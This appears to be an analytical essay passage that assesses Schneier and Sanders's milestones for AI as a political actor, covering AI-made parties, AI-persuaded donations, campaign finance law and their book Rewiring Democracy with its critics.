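Schneier and Sanders's closest example in 2023 was Denmark's Synthetic Party. In 2022, an artist collective built a chatbot that drew on an analysis of past Danish party platforms and discussed political ideology with people on Discord, an online chat service. The party's platform was AI-made, but people had founded the party, and it won no seats because it failed to collect enough signatures to get on the ballot. Newer models could write a more polished platform, but that would have helped only if it made more Danes willing to sign.

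Japan's Team Mirai has had far more electoral success, with 12 seats in the Diet, Japan's parliament. The party uses an AI interviewer to ask voters about policy issues, and Schneier and Sanders report more than 300,000 messages across 16,000 interviews. Party members have cited the interviews in committee hearings, and the party has amended its platform in response to what users said.

Team Mirai uses AI to gather opinions, and the party's human members decide what to do with them. People who choose to talk to a party's chatbot may differ from other voters, so the interviews cannot replace a representative poll. Team Mirai's example suggests that a party can put AI at the centre of its public image and still win seats, as Schneier and Sanders had predicted for multiparty systems. It is unclear how many of its votes came from the AI tools and how many from its candidates or policies.

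The Synthetic Party partly met milestone 4, because an AI made its platform. Team Mirai's victories do not meet the rest of the milestone, because humans created that party. A future party could come much closer by letting an AI turn thousands of voter interviews into a platform and then recruiting candidates to run on it. Whether the AI had "created" that party would depend on how much its human organisers had decided beforehand.

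An AI party also differs from an AI candidate. If Victor Miller had won in Cheyenne, a chatbot would have governed through a human mayor. Politicians elected for an AI-created party would make their own decisions and could abandon its platform if they came to disagree with it. Voters and courts would have to accept much less with an AI party, which helps explain why the essay includes one but rejects an elected AI as implausible.

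### Money that an AI earns and donates

Milestone 5 requires an AI to generate profit autonomously and make political campaign contributions. Schneier and Sanders suggest that it could invest seed money from a human, start a business, or persuade people to give their own money to a cause.

The earning condition in Milestone 5 depends heavily on the word "autonomously". Trading software made profits without human approval of each trade long before 2023, and Schneier and Sanders mention it as a related case. But its owners set its purpose and keep the proceeds. An AI that made money this way and handed it all to its owner would have no more political influence than any other profitable machine. Milestone 5 matters because the AI itself would also give the money to a campaign.

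There is good evidence that AI can persuade people to donate. In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and others to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a control conversation, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The sums were small, and people may give more freely from a bonus they have just received than from their own savings. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

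Tech for Campaigns, a group that helps Democrats, ran a similar test by email in 2023, sending human-written and AI-aided versions of fundraising emails for real campaigns. The emails written with Google's Bard brought in 3.5 times as much money per hour of work, according to Axios' *AI turbocharges campaign fundraising* (2024). This measure depends on writing speed as well as persuasion. If two emails each raise $700, but one takes an hour to write and the other takes three and a half, the faster one scores 3.5 times higher.

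In both cases the money belonged to the donors, and people had chosen the cause. The AI-run super PAC in New Hampshire comes closer to meeting the donating condition, but a super PAC may only spend independently of candidates, not contribute to their campaigns. Its spending would not fit the milestone's wording even if the AI had earned the money itself.

US law makes it difficult for an AI to donate in its own name. The Federal Election Campaign Act regulates contributions by "persons", which it defines as individuals and organisations such as partnerships, corporations and unions. An AI is none of these, so the donor would have to be whoever legally owned the money. A corporation run by an AI could not give directly to a federal candidate, but it could fund a super PAC, and some states allow corporate gifts to state candidates. An employee could not get around the federal ban by giving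 the company's money as a personal gift, because the act also prohibits contributions in another person's name.

The most plausible route is probably a company in one of those states where an AI chooses both how to make money and which candidates to support. Political spending by AI companies is different, however large, because people run those companies and decide which campaigns to fund.

None of these AI systems earned a profit and then donated it to a campaign, so none of them meets milestone 5.

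## From the essay to Rewiring Democracy

In 2023, Schneier and Sanders listed events that would show AI had become a political actor. *Rewiring Democracy* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) addresses the wider question of whether AI will spread political power among more people or concentrate it. MIT Press published the book on 21 October 2025. It has 43 short chapters, and chapters 2, 12, 28, 34, 38, 40 and 41 are available online.

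The book covers election politics, lawmaking, government agencies, courts and citizens. In *My Latest Book*, a September 2025 blog post, Schneier said that much of the book was speculation. He and Sanders generally took an optimistic view of what AI could do, partly because people need to imagine a range of possible futures before they can steer towards the ones they want.

Schneier and Sanders treat democracy as an information system that turns individual preferences into group decisions and carries out those decisions. On this view, AI could change almost any part of democracy, because almost all of it involves processing information. For example, a candidate has to learn what voters want, and an agency has to work out who qualifies for a benefit.

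### Speed, scale, scope and sophistication

The book's framework dates from November 2023, four months after the essay. Schneier, in *Ten Ways AI Will Change Democracy*, named four dimensions in which AI could change society: speed, scale, scope and sophistication. Sanders later explained the terms in an interview with Big Think:

- Speed means that AI can make decisions faster. A party that has just won power could use it to revise many laws in its first months.
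- Scale means that AI can perform more tasks at the same time. A candidate for governor of Tokyo used an AI avatar to answer more than 8,000 questions from voters, according to Next Big Idea Club's *Democracy 2.0*, in which Schneier and Sanders summarise their book.
- Scope means that AI can perform more types of task. The same chatbot can draft a section on farm machinery and another on street lighting.
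- Sophistication means that AI can take more factors into account. Sanders said that people can keep perhaps five to seven ideas in their heads at once.

Schneier expected the greatest upheavals where a change in degree becomes a change in kind. For example, courts can handle their caseload partly because writing a legal complaint takes time and money. If AI made writing one almost free, people could file thousands of cases and overwhelm the courts. Higher filing fees would burden the poor, so the courts might need their own AI to handle the AI-written cases, though Schneier didn't think that sounded like a great idea either.

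*Ten Ways* also lists ten roles for AI, including lawmaker, lawyer, law enforcer and political proxy. Most of these roles correspond to chapters in the book, so the book's structure seems to be based more on this list than on the six milestones.

### What became of the milestones

Schneier and Sanders do not appear to have published a scorecard for their six milestones. In their summary for Next Big Idea Club, they cite Denmark's Synthetic Party and the Brazilian law written by ChatGPT to illustrate AI's reach, but they do not measure these cases against milestones 4 and 2, respectively.

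The book's table of contents suggests that most of the essay's subjects survived in another form:

| Milestone in the essay | Closest chapters in the book |
|---|---|
| 1. Testimony under an AI's name | Listening to constituents; helping citizens advocate |
| 2. An amendment written by an AI | Writing laws; negotiating legislation |
| 3. AI messages outscore consultants' | Talking to voters; conducting polls |
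| 4. A party created by an AI | Organising a political campaign |
| 5. An AI earns and donates money | Fundraising for politics |
| 6. One policy in many jurisdictions | No close match |

None of the chapter titles in *Rewiring Democracy* refers to an AI that founds a party, donates its own profits or gets the same policy adopted in several places, though titles are only a rough guide to what the chapters cover.

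Microlegislation, the idea behind milestone 2, has lasted better. Schneier still expected AI to be good at slipping tiny changes into large bills, according to InformationWeek's *Bruce Schneier: 5 Ways AI Could Shake Up Democracy*. In *AIs Hacking the Law*, a November 2026 blog post, he quoted researchers who had used language models to find a substantial number of loopholes in German law that, to their knowledge, nobody had recorded before. This is good evidence for the first half of Schneier's 2021 prediction, that AI would find such weaknesses. The researchers did not try to get a legislature to adopt a new loophole, which is a different task.

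The milestones are easier to test than the book's broader predictions because they describe specific events. The book predicts, for example, that AI will help make laws more complex, but American laws were already becoming more complex, so it is harder to tell whether AI contributed.

### From AI authors to legislators with AI

The essay is mostly about AI acting in its own name, while the book is mostly about people using AI to gain or share power. This fairly describes the change for lawmaking, as Sanders and Schneier showed in January 2025 with *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, which begins its argument with what legislators want.

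A legislature that distrusts the executive has a reason to write detailed laws, because agencies cannot decide details that the law already settles. Sanders and Schneier cite a study of US federal laws from 1993 to 2014, which measured how precisely Congress had specified the roles of different agencies and officials. Major laws were 65 percent more complex when different parties controlled Congress and the White House. In June 2024 the Supreme Court gave Congress another reason to write detailed laws by overturning the *Chevron* doctrine, under which agencies had broad power to fill in the details of unclear laws.

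Writing detailed laws takes expertise and staff time, which many legislators lack. They often get help from lobbyists, who represent their clients' interests. Sanders and Schneier expect AI to do some of this work more cheaply, letting legislators cover more topics in more detail. That would shift power from the executive to the legislature.

Sanders and Schneier acknowledge that Congress also has strong political reasons to be vague. AI does little to change those reasons. Two parties might agree that a factory's emissions should be "reasonable" but disagree on the number, even if a chatbot can draft the clause quickly. AI is therefore more likely to add detail where legislators agree on what they want but lack the staff to write it down.

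Schneier and Sanders had also changed their view of AI authorship. In the essay, the passage of a law was a milestone because AI had written it. In 2025 they wrote that it might have made no difference if the Brazilian councillors had known about ChatGPT's role. They now cared more about which branch of government would gain from the new tool.

*Rewiring Democracy* differs from the essay mainly in emphasis, though. Schneier and Sanders had already written in 2023 that people could give an AI its political goals, and milestone 3 is about a tool that campaigns would use.

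### Courts, agencies and citizens

The six milestones concern elections and lawmaking, apart from the public comments to agencies in milestone 1. The book also covers what happens after a law passes. In 2024, for example, a US federal judge began using AI to help interpret the plain meaning of words in the law. Neither he nor the Brazilian councillor needed anyone's permission. Schneier and Sanders conclude that AI will spread fastest where officials can adopt it on their own, whatever the public thinks.

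In an excerpt published by The Preamble, Schneier and Sanders say that AI is not yet good enough for the high-stakes work of lawyers, but that people should hope it improves because many cannot afford good legal representation.

Government agencies may be where AI most changes who has power. The Biden administration disclosed more than 2,000 uses of AI across federal agencies in 2024. A new president normally has to work through a large civil service, whose members may resist orders or carry them out slowly. If an AI does the same work, the president's appointees can alter thousands of decisions at once by changing its instructions.

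This complicates the prediction in *AI Will Write Complex Laws*. Detailed statutes would leave agencies with fewer decisions to make, but AI could give the president tighter control over the decisions that remained. Whether Congress or the president gained overall would depend on which change was larger.

Ohio has used AI to revise its whole administrative code, and the project's leaders said they aimed to remove millions of words of outdated or redundant text. Schneier and Sanders point out that another government could use the same technology to strip out protections for a group of people.

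They also give examples of outsiders using AI. In 2024, congressional candidates running against incumbents in Georgia and Pennsylvania used it for personalised robocalls and frequent blog posts. The Workers Lab, an American nonprofit, is developing apps that help service workers report safety violations. But well-funded incumbents can buy the same tools, so cheaper campaigning does not necessarily narrow the gap between them and their challengers.

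### The political proxy

Chapter 38 is the strongest evidence that Schneier and Sanders still thought of AI as a political actor. In an excerpt published by AI Frontiers as *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), they imagine an AI that learns a citizen's political views and at first only advises the citizen on how to vote. It could later cast votes itself, asking for guidance only when unsure what the citizen wanted. In the most radical version, millions of these proxies would debate and vote on legislation together.

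Schneier and Sanders see benefits in this. Most ballot measures offer only yes or no, so a popular idea can fail because the proposal is badly worded. Proxies could consider many versions and find one that most people would accept. They could also let people vote on hundreds of questions they would never have time to study.

A proxy acts for a voter, so it does not need political goals of its own. If it misjudges the voter's opinion, the voter can correct it. This fits the book's wider picture of people using AI. Another proposal in the same chapter, to have AI proxies represent animals and future generations, fits much less well. A forest cannot correct its proxy. Whoever instructs the AI would decide what the forest's interests were, while the AI would appear in the debate as the forest's representative. This comes close to milestone 1, although Schneier and Sanders say they do not mean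 that AIs should get the vote.

In *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not.* (2026), Schneier later criticised AI companies for treating a chatbot's words as protected speech when someone tries to regulate them, and as the machine's own doing when they cause harm. He argued that text no person chose is a product, and that the company that built the model should answer for it. A legislature could still accept testimony under an AI's name, as the essay predicted, but on Schneier's view it should not let that name obscure which company is responsible.

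### What the authors recommend

The book's recommendations have four parts:

- Reform how companies develop AI, with more transparency, public oversight and limits on exploiting people's data.
- Resist harmful uses, such as automated surveillance with facial recognition.
- Use AI responsibly where it improves government, for example by translating information or speeding up administrative decisions.
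- Renovate institutions that AI could disrupt, including rules on political advertising that never anticipated deepfakes.

In *How to build AI for democracy*, an excerpt from chapter 40, Schneier and Sanders say regulators should worry less about technical details such as a model's size and more about what developers and users do. They write that AIs "are not people" and have only the agency people choose to give them. A campaign that used AI to deceive voters would then be responsible for the deception, and penalties would have to be large enough to deter it.

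Their most distinctive proposal is public AI, meaning models that public institutions would develop under democratic control to compete with commercial ones. They argue that a company has to satisfy its shareholders, while voters can replace a government that runs its AI badly. Schneier and Sanders admit that a government could also build AI to oppress its citizens, so public ownership helps only where democratic control already works.

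Schneier and Nathan Sanders's main example of public AI is Apertus, a language model built by researchers at Swiss universities. In a June 2026 essay on Senator Bernie Sanders's AI wealth fund, they praised Apertus's transparency and respect for copyright but conceded that it does not seriously compete with the latest commercial models on performance. That weakens the case for public AI as a competitor, since most people would probably choose the more capable chatbot. The performance gap matters less for government work, where an agency may reasonably accept a weaker model that outsiders can inspect.

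In the same essay, Schneier and Nathan Sanders discuss the senator's plan for the government to take half the stock of the leading AI companies. They do not oppose it outright, but they think there are better ways to achieve its goals. A government that owned so much stock would profit from the companies' growth, so it might be lenient with them. The two writers would prefer to share the wealth through taxes, such as one on the energy data centers use.

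### Criticism and replies

Virginia Eubanks (2025) objected to the book's definition of democracy in her *Nature* review, *AI Has a Democracy Problem*. She argued that people form their preferences by taking part in politics, so government cannot simply collect and process preferences. For example, attitudes to smoking and seatbelts changed over time, and a system that had only recorded the old attitudes would have missed the change.

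Schneier and Sanders make much the same point in chapter 38, where they warn that proxies could weaken people's ability to take part in democracy, because education and debate help create political views. This is a good answer to the charge that they overlooked the problem, but it doesn't fix their definition. A perfectly accurate proxy does no harm if preferences are just inputs, but it could leave people with poorer views if they develop those views by arguing with each other.

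In a 2026 review of *Rewiring Democracy*, Robert Diab shares this objection and adds one about courts. Schneier and Sanders compare AI with existing institutions, which are often opaque and biased. They would allow courts to use AI if the parties consent, the court discloses the use and a human can review the result. Diab doubts that these safeguards would preserve public trust, since people accept a verdict partly because other people reached it through moral and social judgment. How much this matters probably depends on the case. Two companies disputing a small invoice may accept an AI's decision, but a defendant facing prison has much more reason to want a human judge.

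Diab also questions Schneier and Sanders's assumption that AI will spread from the bottom up, because a few companies control the most powerful systems. AI can spread from the bottom up even under that control. A city councillor can start using ChatGPT without asking anyone, and thousands of such choices can leave governments dependent on one supplier. Schneier and Sanders acknowledge the danger, and in June 2026 they called the concentration of power among "tech oligarchs" the most urgent risk from AI.

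*Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality* is harsher about the book's evidence and remedies. Its reviewer complains that Schneier and Sanders list AI products without assessing how well they work. At a talk covered by Data & Society's *A Roadmap for Rewiring Democracy in the Age of AI* (2025), Schneier defended optimism in general terms, arguing that people who see only AI's harms will not be able to steer it. That is a reason to look for good uses, but it does not show that a particular product works.

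The reviewer also finds the principles in chapter 41 too vague. One says AI should be "widely available", and the reviewer suggests demanding universal availability instead. Another calls for transparency, which the reviewer thinks is of little use when even engineers cannot explain a model's output. But the transparency Schneier and Sanders want in chapter 40 includes disclosing how companies build their systems and when governments use them. A company can disclose its training data, and an agency can disclose that it used AI, even if neither can explain a particular answer.

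Their later proposals are more specific. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation*, called for universal access to AI and an excise tax on the energy that large AI data centers use. The revenue would help cut payroll taxes and support unemployment insurance. The plan would also bar companies from controlling chips, computing infrastructure and AI models together, and give workers at least 40 percent of the board seats at the largest corporations.

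This largely answers the complaint about vagueness, but not the reviewer's doubt that the US government would ever adopt such measures. Schneier and Sanders reply that Democrats would gain more by trying than by giving up, and that some Republicans might help them override a presidential veto. Schneier was less hopeful in *Reclaiming AI for the Public Good* (2026), published the day before the plan appeared on his blog. He wrote that very little would get done as long as money controlled politics.
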